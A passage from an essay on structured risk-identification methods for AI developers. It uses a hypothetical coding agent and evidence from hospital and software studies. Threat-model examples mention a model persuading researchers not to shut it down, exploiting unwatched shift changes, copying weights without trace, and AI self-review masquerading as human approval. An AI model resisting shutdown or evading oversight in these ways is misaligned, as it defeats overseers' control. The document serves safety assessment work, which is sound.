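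Google DeepMind researchers did something similar with published scenarios in which AI causes an existential catastrophe by accident. They sorted the scenarios into a grid. The three columns covered how a model could come to have the wrong aims, either by exploiting flaws in the objective its developers gave it, by learning a different goal that happened to fit its training, or both. The two rows covered paths to catastrophe, one in which a single kind of system seeks power and one in which several systems interact. Two of the six boxes were empty. An empty box might mean that nobody has thought of the scenario or that the combination makes no sense, and somebody has to work out which.

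Koessler and Schuett try this with a general classification of global catastrophes by the system affected, how the harm spreads and why people fail to prevent it. The classification mentions AI only as a weapon, but by combining its categories, they arrive at a scenario in which food supplies that depend entirely on AI collapse after people have come to trust machines more than themselves.

A full grid can make a team overconfident, even though its categories may leave out a risk. Ziosi and colleagues repeat the warning that taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to keep at least two typologies of catastrophic risk and several taxonomies for each source of risk, and to update them every three or six months. This is a lot of work. Google DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks, for example, had 23 authors.

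### SWIFT and HAZOP

The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) is a guided brainstorm. The facilitator divides a process into steps and prepares guide words, such as "timing" and "amount", that suit the system. At each step the facilitator uses these words to ask the group "what if" questions, then asks what would happen next and what safeguards already exist. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, describe a workshop at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The first step was to obtain the list of patients for a clinic, so the facilitators asked "What if the patient list was not obtained".

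Larkfield found its logging problem this way. In the same workshop, the guide word "timing" might lead the facilitator to ask, "What if an approval comes late?" An engineer then mentions that the agent splits large changes in two and asks for approval of each half. If the reviewer approves the first half and goes home, a database stays half converted all night, and the midnight backup copies it in that state. The agent has followed every rule and nothing has broken, which is probably why nobody had raised the problem.

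A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, is more detailed. The team states how each part of a system should work (the design intent) and applies every guide word to it. For the flow in a pipe, the guide words "no", "more" and "less" give no flow, too much flow and too little flow. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

These words fit human supervision of AI rather badly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes another set: no, partial, wrong level, deferred, assumed and as-if. In the exercise that uses them, a person who makes safety decisions has 90 minutes, without automated help, to apply them to a system and find unrecorded reasons to doubt its safety. The table shows how Larkfield might interpret these words for the design intent that a second engineer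 reads every change to a shared system before it runs.

| Guide word | Possible deviation at Larkfield |
|---|---|
| No | The agent treats a shared system as private and never asks for approval |
| Partial | The second engineer reads the agent's summary of the change and skips the code |
| Wrong level | A new employee approves a change that only the head of infrastructure understands |
| Deferred | Urgent changes run first, and nobody goes back to read them |
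| Assumed | Each team assumes that the other has approved the change |
| As-if | The second engineer has another copy of the agent do the review, and the record shows a human approval |

The "assumed" row repeats the logging risk. The "as-if" row is new and more worrying, because Larkfield's own records would show the control working.

HAZOP takes patience because the questions multiply quickly. If the agent's work has four steps and each step has five things to check, six guide words produce 120 questions, most with dull answers. Even the lighter SWIFT can produce more findings than a company can use. *Prospective methods for identifying perioperative risk‐assessment methods for patient safety*, a systematic review of research on risks around surgery, describes a SWIFT study that listed 102 risks. The participants or researchers estimated that the top 20 recommendations covered about 75%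 of the total risk. A hospital might reasonably stop early on that basis, but the case for doing so is weaker at an AI company, where the estimates for rare disasters are largely guesses.

Both techniques also depend on the guide words, and HAZOP depends on the design intent too. A team that asks how practice could depart from the approval rule is unlikely to ask whether the rule makes sense. Larkfield can at least say what its coding agent is for, but the developer of a general-purpose model that millions of people use for many different purposes will struggle to write down a design intent.

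### The fishbone diagram

With a fishbone diagram, a team works backward from a harm to its causes. It writes the harm at the "head" of a fish and draws the main categories of cause as bones along the spine. Common categories are equipment, people, environment, methods, management and money. Within each category, the team keeps asking "why?" and "how might that occur?" until the answers stop being useful. In Koessler and Schuett's example, a plane's tyre fails. One cause, under equipment, is that the tyres do not match, possibly because somebody replaced an old tyre with a newer version.

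Larkfield puts "somebody copies the model weights and leaves no trace" at the head. Under "people", the team asks how somebody without access to the weights could reach them. One answer is through the login of someone who has access. The team then asks how that could happen. The agent works with the login of whichever engineer started it, and some tasks run for days. When an engineer leaves the company, Larkfield blocks new logins from her account but does not end the sessions already open. So an agent can go on working with the access of somebody who left last week, and anyone who can send it instructions has that access too.

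Koessler and Schuett suggest that AI companies draw a fishbone diagram for dangerous behaviour during tests, such as a model avoiding shutdown. One category of causes could be the researchers, since the model might persuade one of them not to shut it down. Another could be the testing process, which might leave the model unwatched at some point, such as during a change of shift. In another version of the diagram, the bones are the stages of development in order, from planning to monitoring after release.

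The technique is quick and simple, but it handles interacting causes badly. Suppose Larkfield's engineers trust the agent and therefore read its changes less carefully. They notice fewer of its mistakes, so its record looks cleaner, and they trust it more. A fishbone diagram can put "engineers trust the agent" and "reviews are careless" on separate bones, or one behind the other, but it can't show the loop. For this reason, Koessler and Schuett consider the technique unsuitable for risks such as competitive dynamics. They also warn that the diagram depends on its categories, and that asking "why?" may produce nothing new when people have already thought about a problem for a long time.

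A more basic limit of the fishbone is that somebody must think of the harm first, so it is better at finding unknown causes of a known harm than at finding unknown harms.

### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) goes in the other direction. The team divides a system or process into parts or steps, lists how each can fail, and works out the causes and effects of each failure. It records these in a worksheet, usually with the existing controls.

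One failure at the step where Larkfield's agent runs a change is that a command times out and the agent can't tell whether it worked. The cause is a slow server, and the effect is that the agent tries again. Repeating most commands does no harm, but one command replaces the oldest backup with a new one, so each repeat deletes another old backup. Several identical commands within a few minutes would be a sign of the problem, and a control would be to make the agent check what happened before it repeats anything. Nobody at Larkfield would have put "we lose our old backups" at the head of a fishbone diagram, because nobody connected the agent with backups.

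*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes a version for AI that covers failures in data, models, tools, operating environments, human processes and governance. Besides timeouts, its examples include unclear escalation paths, weak change control and automation bias (trusting a machine's output too readily). These human problems affect whether anyone detects and contains a technical failure, so a worksheet that lists only technical failures would make Larkfield look safer than it is.

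Teams often also rate the failures. In the healthcare version (HFMEA) that Potts and colleagues used at the London service, participants scored the likelihood and severity of each failure from 1 to 5, and the two scores together determined a colour from green to red. Only amber and red failures were examined further. This scoring is really risk analysis. A company that wants a complete register should keep the green and yellow failures too, because the scores depend on the participants' judgement, which may be wrong.

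FMEA is hard to apply to AI models because nobody can divide them into parts with known functions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers fit a model's internal structure to data, so they have no complete blueprint of its logic. Larkfield can avoid some of this difficulty by dividing up the agent's work instead of the model. The worksheet will then list unsafe code as a possible failure, but probably not the circumstances that would lead the agent to write it.

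*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* also reports that failures rarely stay within a single component, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents combine the unpredictability of language models with the compounding effects of decisions they make on their own. An FMEA worksheet usually covers one failure at a time. If Larkfield lists 50 failures, there are 1,225 possible pairs, too many for anyone to discuss. Some harms also occur without any component failing. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts to AI systems, is meant to catch these harms as well as failures that spread. The team starts from the losses it wants to prevent, maps how people and machines control the system, and then asks how each command could be unsafe.

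### Koessler and Schuett's review

Koessler and Schuett, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote the first detailed review of established risk assessment techniques for companies trying to build human-level AI. Earlier researchers had mostly applied one technique at a time. The most similar earlier work, a blog post, covered several techniques in much less depth. The only earlier academic review of several techniques, by Barrett and Baum in 2017, dealt with one scenario, in which a single extremely capable AI escapes control. It suggested using diagrams that break a catastrophe into yes-or-no events.

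They began with the techniques in the IEC 31010 standard and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than 100. They dropped techniques that cover only risks to the business, neglect rare disasters, check how reliably people do routine tasks, or deal mainly with hardware. They preferred techniques that handle complex interactions, bring together people with different knowledge and look ahead.

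Ten techniques remained, three of them for identifying risks. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend one, typologies and taxonomies, and recommend the other two, the fishbone method and scenario analysis. In scenario analysis, a team picks a few driving forces, combines them into possible futures and looks for the risks in each. Larkfield might combine strict or loose regulation with many or few competitors, which gives four futures. With loose regulation and many competitors, the sales team would probably ask to give customers the agent before testing is finished.

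Koessler and Schuett left SWIFT, HAZOP and FMEA out of their ten techniques. They thought that HAZOP and FMEA, as traditional hardware techniques, might be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, which involve many interacting events. They left out SWIFT because it resembles the fishbone, which has no fixed guide words and so gives people more freedom. So even the best-known advocates of structure for AI developers want only enough of it to stop a group from wandering, and they would accept some loss of thoroughness in return for flexibility. Their position is fairly close to that of the defenders of expert review, who also want people to be free to follow what they notice.

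Koessler and Schuett's central claim is that "without a structured approach to risk identification, organizations will likely miss risks". They also say that a team using a fishbone diagram is less likely to miss sources of risk than one using plain brainstorming. They base these claims on how the techniques work and don't compare the number of risks that each approach finds. They say that AI companies also need methods made for AI, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, and that a technique can create a false sense of security when the people using it don't understand it.

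### Later support for structured techniques

Several researchers have since made similar recommendations. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) criticizes developers most directly, noting that their frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasting but describe no systematic way of identifying hazards, although ISO's guidelines call for one. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP and FMEA among the strategies it borrows for systems built on language models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, holds that developers must approach hazards consistently and define them clearly. It also concedes that nobody yet knows which hazardous events a developer of the most advanced AI should list, and a structured technique cannot settle that alone.

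Touzet and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, want developers to write out each step from a hazard to a harm before they estimate any probabilities. They find that published scenarios tend to cover one area, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the path to harm. Developers then measure what is easy to measure, mainly a model's capabilities, and can miss how an attacker would behave or choose a target. Touzet and colleagues also point to nuclear power and aviation, which became much safer after they made risk management routine. They claim only that risk modelling is part of the explanation, which is sensible because these industries also improved their equipment, training and regulation, and we can't tell from their history how much the techniques contributed.

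Bengio and colleagues list fishbone diagrams, taxonomies, scenario planning and threat modelling among the ways to identify AI risks. They describe threat modelling and taxonomies as prominent, and report that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is still limited.

This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests, because a fairly small group of people is making the case, mostly from the same standards, though they may well be right. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI co-wrote both Touzet and colleagues' work and Ziosi and colleagues' work. Malcolm Murray, also of SaferAI, worked with Touzet, was a chapter lead for Bengio and colleagues' report, and took part in SaferAI's scoring of safety frameworks.

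### The case for structure

The most intuitive argument for structured techniques is that people forget things. If somebody asks Larkfield's engineers what worries them about the agent, they will talk about stolen weights and rogue behaviour. Nobody will mention that a slow server could make the agent repeat a backup command. Yet several of them would recognise the problem at once if a facilitator asked what happens when a command times out. A fixed list of questions prompts people to bring up what they already know, about dull steps as well as exciting ones.

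This argument applies to risks that somebody in the room could recognise. If nobody at Larkfield knows that an engineer's old sessions stay active after they leave, a question about departing staff may still prompt someone to check. But if nobody has imagined a type of failure, and no guide word or category hints at it, the group will answer the question without finding it. Structured techniques are much better at reminding people of risks they know about than at revealing ones they don't, and the AI risks that worry people most may partly be of the second kind.

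Advocates also value repeatability. A new version of Larkfield's agent may arrive every few weeks, and different people may be available to assess it each time. If each group discusses whatever comes to mind, a change in the list of risks could mean that the agent has changed or just that a different engineer came. Using the same steps and questions each time gives the company a better chance of telling the difference. Potts and colleagues make this point about hospitals, where a structured method could reduce variation between analysts by guiding them to the relevant information. They add that there is little evidence on which methods do this best, and they cite a trial in which two groups using FMEA on the same process identified few of the same risks.

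The last argument for structured techniques is traceability, the ability to work out later why a risk is or isn't on the list. After an unstructured meeting, Larkfield has notes on the worries people raised. After a HAZOP, it also has a record of the questions that identified no risks. If an accident follows, the company can check whether the team never asked about that risk, asked and saw no problem, or saw a problem and dismissed it. Each of these failures calls for a different remedy. Over several assessments, the company can also see which questions never add a risk to the list and replace them.

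*A framework to support risk assessment in hospitals* shows that a structured technique can need little equipment. Staff get a card for each step of an assessment, with a question such as "What could go wrong?" and prompts to consider extreme cases and organisational as well as clinical events. They write their findings on a form. An AI developer could use the same method in an afternoon.

Traceability also helps outsiders. If Anthropic published the questions behind its claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, a critic could point out a missing one. At present, a critic has to think of a new pathway and then argue that Anthropic overlooked it.

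None of this guarantees good answers. A tired team can write "no issues" in 120 boxes, and the worksheet will look much like one from a careful team. Larkfield could reasonably adopt a worksheet for its records and still doubt that it works better than asking its three best engineers.

### The case for combining techniques

Some advocates of structured techniques think no single technique is enough. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to use several together, citing IEC 31010, which recommends multiple techniques and a variety of viewpoints for "very novel, complex or challenging issues, where there is high uncertainty and little experience". Potts and colleagues came to the same view after comparing SWIFT with HFMEA at the London service and finding limited overlap between them. They recommend combining several methods with data from other sources, including reviews of past incidents.

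Some arithmetic shows why this could work. If one technique finds a share *d*₁ of the existing risks and another finds a share *d*₂, and each is equally likely to find a risk whether or not the other has found it, together they find

1 − (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)

Suppose 100 risks exist at Larkfield and each technique finds half of them. The second technique finds half of the 50 that the first one missed, so the total is 75. A third technique of the same quality would bring it to about 88, so three mediocre techniques together can find more risks than one very good one.

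However, the independence condition is hard to meet. Suppose that 30 of the 100 risks involve things that nobody at Larkfield knows. A technique that finds 50 risks then finds them all among the other 70, and two such techniques together find about 64. More techniques bring the total closer to 70 but never past it if only Larkfield's staff answer the questions. At that point, an outsider with different knowledge is more useful than another technique.

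Koessler and Schuett want companies to use several techniques, but they also suggest using one technique's output in another, such as taking the categories for a fishbone diagram from a taxonomy. This saves time and keeps the terms consistent. However, if the taxonomy has no category for the agent's memory, the fishbone will omit it too. For finding new risks, I think it is better to run the techniques separately and merge the results afterwards.

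Larkfield could start by asking its senior engineers to write down their worries, which preserves what expert review does well. A separate group of people who use the agent every day could then go through the agent's work with SWIFT. The security staff could draw a fishbone diagram for stolen weights without seeing either list. Larkfield should compare its findings with other developers' lists last, so that those lists don't steer the other searches. The register's line on method would then show which risks came from only one source.

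This takes time. At the London service, the SWIFT workshop took two hours and the HFMEA workshop six, and the researchers had set both lengths to fit a single day. Larkfield can't repeat every technique for every version of its agent. Koessler and Schuett suggest that companies weigh the cost of a technique against the value of the information it provides. For Larkfield, that might mean a short SWIFT session for each update and the full set before the agent gets access to something new, such as the internet or customers' data. If there is time for only two techniques, who takes part probably matters as much as which two are used.

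## Whether structured techniques find more risks

Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing the risks missed by a team at an AI company using a structured technique with those missed by a team that only talked. The nearest evidence comes from hospitals and software engineering. Hospital researchers have mostly compared structured techniques with each other or with records of past incidents, so their results show how much such techniques miss, but not whether experts without one would miss more. Some software researchers included reviewers who worked without a procedure, and their results depend heavily on the kind of structure the other reviewers used.

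### Two workshops at one clinic

At the London warfarin service, Potts and colleagues had one team use SWIFT and another use HFMEA. Each team had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, none of whom had used such a technique before. The same facilitators ran both workshops in the same room on the same day, and both teams worked from the same diagram, which divided the service's work into seven steps. The main differences were the technique, the people and the length of the workshop, which was three times as long for HFMEA.

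The SWIFT team listed 61 risks and the HFMEA team 72. If both lists were nearly complete, they would be nearly the same. Two of the researchers compared them entry by entry. At first they agreed only moderately on which entries matched, partly because many overlapped without being identical. For example, one team wrote that staff might not know about a patient's transport needs, and the other wrote that staff might not know about a patient's special requirements in general. The researchers added a category for partial matches and settled their disagreements by discussion.

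| | SWIFT team's list | HFMEA team's list |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The matches differ slightly between the columns because one team sometimes split a risk that the other team listed once.

More than half of each list was missing from the other, including some serious risks. The HFMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 failures that it thought deserved further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match, including recording the wrong dose. The SWIFT team chose three risks as especially important. Two were on the HFMEA list, but the HFMEA team had not rated them as high risks.

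Agreement varied a lot between steps. For the blood test that shows how quickly a patient's blood clots, each team listed five risks, and four of them matched. For scheduling an appointment, the SWIFT team listed five risks and the HFMEA team listed 13, and none matched fully. A blood test can probably go wrong in only a few ways, while scheduling depends on many people and records.

Potts and colleagues conclude that HFMEA was more effective because its list was longer and contained more serious risks. But the SWIFT team listed about 30 risks an hour and the HFMEA team about 13, excluding its lunch break. The HFMEA team also used part of its time for scoring. A company with six hours available might therefore find more risks by running three SWIFT workshops with different people, although nobody has tested this.

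It is also hard to attribute each team's findings to its technique, because each technique had only one team and the teams had different members. In the trial that Potts and colleagues cite, the two FMEA teams described the process in similar ways but found few of the same risks, and they disagreed on how severe the shared risks were. If two teams disagree that much when they use the same technique, much of the difference between the SWIFT and HFMEA lists may come from who took part. This weakens the argument that structured techniques make assessments repeatable, because the answers still depend on the people even when the questions are standardised.

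### How many risks both teams missed

Potts and colleagues used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many risks existed, by the capture-recapture method. Biologists use this method to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share of it has marks. At the clinic, the SWIFT team's 61 risks are the marked fish. The HFMEA team found about 23 of them, counting each partial match as half, which is 37% or 38%. If it also found about that share of all the risks, then its 72 risks are about that share of the total. The general formula is

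total ≈ (*n*₁ × *n*₂) ÷ *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of matches. This formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman corrects for that:

total ≈ (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1 = (62 × 73) ÷ 24 − 1 ≈ 188

Potts and colleagues report a total of 190 risks. If that total is right, the SWIFT team found 32% of them and the HFMEA team found 38%. Together the two teams listed about 110 different risks, so about 80 would be on neither list.

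The estimate is rough because it depends on how strictly someone judges whether two sentences describe the same risk. The formula gives more than 250 risks if only full matches count, and about 150 if partial matches count as full ones.

The more important problem is that the two teams were probably not independent. The method also assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Both problems make the estimate too low.

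Shared blind spots are the simplest case. The two teams had the same mix of jobs, came from the same institutions, and had the same facilitators and diagram. Suppose the clinic had 100 more risks that nobody with this background would think of when looking at this diagram. Neither team would list any of them, so the lists and their overlap would stay the same, and the formula would still give 190 when the true number was 290. The formula can only estimate how many risks people like these could have found in this way.

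Differences in how hard risks are to find have a similar effect. If there are 40 obvious risks and 200 obscure ones, and each team finds three-quarters of the obvious ones and a fifth of the obscure ones, each list has 70 entries. About 30 of them match, and the formula gives about 160 risks instead of 240. Both teams look more thorough than they are because most of the matches are obvious risks.

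The estimate can also be too high if each team knows about things the other doesn't, because their lists will then overlap less than independent lists would. Matching the teams by job made this less likely. So 190 is more likely to be too low than too high, and each team probably found less than about a third of the risks that existed.

If Larkfield had two teams assess its coding agent separately, a small overlap between their lists of risks would therefore be good evidence that both lists have large gaps, but a large overlap would be much weaker evidence that the lists are complete.

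### Risks outside the diagram

Potts and colleagues could compare the workshops' results with risks the clinic had already identified in other ways. Root cause analyses of past incidents and interviews with staff had indicated that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, for instance between the clinic and their family doctor. Both teams' lists left these risks out almost entirely. The diagram, drawn before either team met, showed only the work that the service itself controlled, so no step prompted anyone to ask what happened beyond it. Potts and colleagues point out that neither SWIFT nor HFMEA rules out such questions.

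Both teams also largely missed subjects that the service's governance board had discussed. The board had spent a lot of time on which machine to use for measuring clotting and how to check its accuracy, and had considered whether the rooms were suitable. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the work involved taking blood, or that a patient's paper record might not match the electronic one.

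The governance board is the closest thing to expert review in this study, because its members discussed whatever seemed important. It raised risks that two structured workshops had missed. The comparison isn't fair, since the board met several times a year and also included doctors, patient representatives and people from other services, while the workshops took one day. But it is evidence against the idea that a structured technique covers everything an open discussion would.

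The same thing could easily happen at Larkfield. Its facilitator divides the agent's work into steps, from when the agent receives a task to when its change runs. The team would probably never discuss the outside suppliers whose software the agent installs, because the suppliers carry out none of these steps. Potts and colleagues recommend that teams write down every issue that falls outside the scope and regularly review whether the scope should change.

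They also report that the HFMEA group began to discuss patients' understanding of their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue, but "parked" it because it did not fit the process. Somebody in an ordinary meeting would probably have written the issue down, but the final list included only one entry related to it, about explaining a new dose.

People who read a finished analysis are also bad at noticing what it omits. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed this in 1978 with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. Their tree listed reasons why a car might not start, with a last branch for all other problems, and participants estimated how often each branch would be the cause. Some participants saw a version with several main branches removed. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have been higher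 by the whole share of the missing branches, but the increase was much smaller. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

This matters for AI developers because the people who approve a launch often see only the finished worksheet. If Larkfield's worksheet has 50 tidy rows about the agent and none about suppliers, its managers will probably not notice that anything is missing. Rough meeting notes may be no more complete, but they look incomplete, so a reader may be more likely to ask what else there is.

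### Checking FMEA against reported incidents

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared FMEA results with failures that had actually happened. The same researchers had also run the trial on whether two FMEA teams agree. Two teams from large teaching hospitals in the same English health trust had each used FMEA to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers checked whether the teams had listed the types of failure found in relevant incidents that staff had reported on the trust's database between January 2006 and January 2009.

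The teams had identified 13 of these 22 incidents, or 59%. Seven of the nine that both teams missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The other two were prescriptions for the wrong route.

These incidents happened before the teams met, so prevention can't explain the omissions, as it might when a company checks its register against later incidents. The teams did not have to predict the most common failure, because it was already in their own trust's records.

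This time the teams' diagram included the relevant step, giving the drug, but they did not write down that somebody might not do it. One of the researchers followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks, watched nurses prepare and give the drugs, and arrived at the same main steps as the teams. In FMEA, the group has to think of the ways each step can fail. A HAZOP team would have had to apply the guide word "no" to this step, and "no dose" would have come up almost automatically. This suggests that a technique's exact questions matter as well as its list of steps, although nobody ran a HAZOP at these hospitals to check.

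Shebl and colleagues also sent the results to 56 professionals who had been invited to join the teams but had not taken part. Only three replied, all senior doctors. One, working without a set procedure, noticed that the two structured teams had left out some important failures, such as those in checking for allergies and in recording the patient's weight and age. However, this doctor was reacting to a finished list, which is easier than writing one, and the other two added no failures.

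The 59% figure comes from 22 reported incidents, all of which had caused little or no harm, so it is not an estimate of coverage. Frequent failures are easier to think of than rare ones, so the teams would probably have done worse on rare, severe failures.

### Software inspections with and without a procedure

Software engineers inspect a requirements specification, the document that sets out what a program must do, by reading it and noting its faults. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) tested whether reviewers find more faults when they follow a procedure. Their subjects were 48 graduate students in computer science, working in teams of three. In a follow-up paper with the same title, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company.

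Each team inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. Each reviewer read alone for up to two hours, and the team then met to agree on a list of faults. The researchers had already found 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, none of them planted, so they could calculate what share of these known faults each team found. Nobody can do this for the risks of an AI system.

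Teams used one of three methods. In the ad hoc method, reviewers got only a classification of fault types, such as missing functions or inconsistent information. In the checklist method, they got a list of general questions taken from industry, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" In the scenario method, each of a team's three members followed a detailed procedure for finding a different class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing or ambiguous functions.

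| Average share of known faults found | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, water level system | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |
| Students, water level system | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |

The scenario teams did best in every row. The checklist teams, which used the industry's standard method at the time, did no better than the ad hoc teams, and among professionals they did significantly worse. In documents of around 30 pages, scenario teams made up of students still missed about half of the faults, and those made up of professionals missed more.

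After the experiment, Porter and Votta applied the scenarios themselves and estimated that these covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. The scenario teams still found more faults overall. Porter and colleagues report that scenario reviewers found more of the faults that their procedure targeted and no fewer of the others. The procedure did not stop reviewers from noticing faults it didn't cover, the worry raised by defenders of expert review. This may be because reviewers could record any fault they saw on the same form, whereas the HFMEA group at the clinic had nowhere to record patients' understanding.

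There are several reasons for caution. The scenario method gives reviewers a procedure and also divides the work among them, so three ad hoc reviewers who each concentrated on a different type of fault might have done equally well. The ad hoc reviewers also had some structure from the classification and their training, and reviewers without these might have found fewer faults. The researchers who wrote the scenarios also compiled the list of known faults, so the scenarios may suit the kinds of fault they tend to notice. Only two professional teams used each method on each document.

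However, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, independently repeated the experiment with the original materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped. They mention difficulties applying the materials in a place with a different culture and different skills. A method that needs the right training may still be worth using, but a company can't assume that handing out the procedure will be enough to get the benefit.

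The evidence against general checklists is more consistent. Hatton (2008), in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections*, analysed 308 inspections of the same piece of code and found no statistically significant benefit from checklists. Porter and Votta think the questions on these checklists are too general and give reviewers no concrete way to answer them.

At Larkfield, a checklist might include the question "Have we considered access by former staff?" Somebody would say yes, because the company blocks their logins. In a scenario, one person would take every account that can reach the model weights, list who can use it, and find out when that access ends. They would discover that the agent's sessions stay open after an engineer leaves. However, people can only write a procedure for finding a kind of problem they already know about, so scenarios are likely to help most with familiar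 kinds of risk in an unfamiliar system.

SWIFT falls between a checklist and a scenario. Its facilitator tells the group where to look, one step at a time, but the "what if" questions are often general. The inspection experiments therefore can't show whether SWIFT finds more risks than an open discussion, but they suggest that Larkfield should make the questions as specific as it can and give participants different things to look for.

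### Security methods and threat catalogues

Security researchers have run experiments on listing what could threaten a system, a task closer to the one AI developers face. Labunets's doctoral thesis, *Security Risk Assessment Methods* (2016), compared CORAS, in which people draw diagrams of threats, with methods based on text and tables. Groups formed from 28 master's students listed about 50% more threats with CORAS than with a textual method. In the next experiment, 29 students working alone listed about 40% more good threats with a different textual method than with CORAS, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

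So neither style of method was reliably better. Students preferred CORAS in both experiments, most clearly in the one where it gave no advantage. Their opinions of a method's usefulness were not significantly related to the number or quality of the threats they found. A company may therefore learn little about how well a workshop identifies risks by asking participants whether they liked it. Participants in both workshops at the London clinic were positive too, even though each team had missed most of what the other found.

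Labunets also found in a pilot study, in which most participants were professionals, that some groups decided their assigned method wasn't working and switched to one they already knew. Some of this surely happens in companies too, so a risk register may name a technique that the team soon abandoned.

None of these experiments included people who worked without a method. Labunets came closer in a two-day exercise with 15 professionals from Italian air traffic companies. They assessed the security of a remote control tower, where staff use cameras to direct aircraft at a distant airport. All used the same structured method, but some also had a catalogue of known threats and protective measures. Two independent experts rated each person's work from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

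Among the participants with security knowledge, the four with a catalogue scored an average of 4.1 for their threats, and the five without one scored 2.8. The difference was statistically significant despite the small groups. Six participants with a catalogue but no security knowledge averaged 2.5. Labunets concludes that non-experts with a catalogue can produce work comparable in quality to that of security experts without one. The evidence for this is weak, because her statistical test did not establish that the two groups were equivalent, and neither group's work was good.

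Labunets used ratings instead of counting threats because people with a catalogue can copy out as many as they like, relevant or not. Her experiment is evidence that a catalogue leads to better lists, but it doesn't show whether the lists are more complete. It also tests only one kind of structure, comparison with other people's lists, and all the participants were already using a structured method.

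Catalogues helped when checklists had not, apparently because they contained actual threats with matching protective measures, while the checklists mostly contained questions. Size also seems to matter. The catalogue written for air traffic had 32 threats, while the general one had 621 threats and about 2,500 pages. One participant saw people get lost in the general catalogue and keep coming up with the same two or three items. A public collection with hundreds of AI risks could have the same effect on Larkfield's team. Another participant recommended relying on one's own experience first, then using the catalogue to pick up general points one might have forgotten.

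One expert called the best piece of work excellent because it was the only one to include a threat specific to air traffic, aircraft getting too close to each other. The other participants also worked in air traffic and must have known that this is the main danger, but the security method they were following may have led them to think about cameras, data and intruders. If Larkfield ran a security assessment of its agent, its team might also describe many ways to break in and forget to mention what the agent could do to customers.

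### Longer lists and overconfidence

Structured techniques tend to produce long lists, and a long list may affect how people feel about the project. *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism of and Over-Confidence* reports four experiments on this by the software researcher Magne Jørgensen, with 151 software developers from Ukraine, Vietnam and Poland and 29 project managers in Norway. He randomly assigned some to name one or three risks and others to look for more. The developers then estimated how many hours they would need to build a small system and how likely the project was to succeed. The managers estimated the chance that a conference would succeed the next year.

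| Experiment | Average number of risks (short list / long list) | Median estimate in hours | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 | 80% / 80% |
| Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 | 80% / 85% |
| Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 | 70% / 80% |
| Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | not asked | 55% / 70% |

People who had listed more risks expected the work to take less time and were generally more confident. For the developers, this combination makes little sense, because success included not overrunning the estimate by more than a quarter, and a lower estimate is easier to overrun. Four companies had previously built the system that the Polish developers estimated, taking a median of about 700 hours. So both Polish groups were far too optimistic, especially the one with the longer lists.

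Most of the differences are not statistically significant on their own, but Jørgensen relies on their pointing the same way in four countries. Combining the four results on confidence by a standard method gives about a 2% chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect. That is fairly good evidence, although the same researcher designed all four experiments to look for the effect.

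He suggests that people name their worst risk first and end with minor ones, which are then freshest in their minds when they make a judgement. In Poland, 15 of the 25 developers who made long lists rated their first risk as highly severe, but only three rated their last one that way. He also suggests that listing risks may make people feel in control of them. In Vietnam, 79% of the developers with long lists rated their own skill at the task as good or very good, compared with 60% of those with short lists.

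Jørgensen does not conclude that people should look for fewer risks. He chose simple projects so that a longer search would be unlikely to reveal anything important, gave people little time, and asked for estimates immediately afterwards. A search that finds a serious new danger should make people less confident. Nobody in his experiments used a technique such as SWIFT or FMEA, so an unusually long expert discussion could just as well have the same effect. But a technique that repeats the same questions at every step will produce many minor entries, and a team that works through the steps in order may well finish on a minor one.

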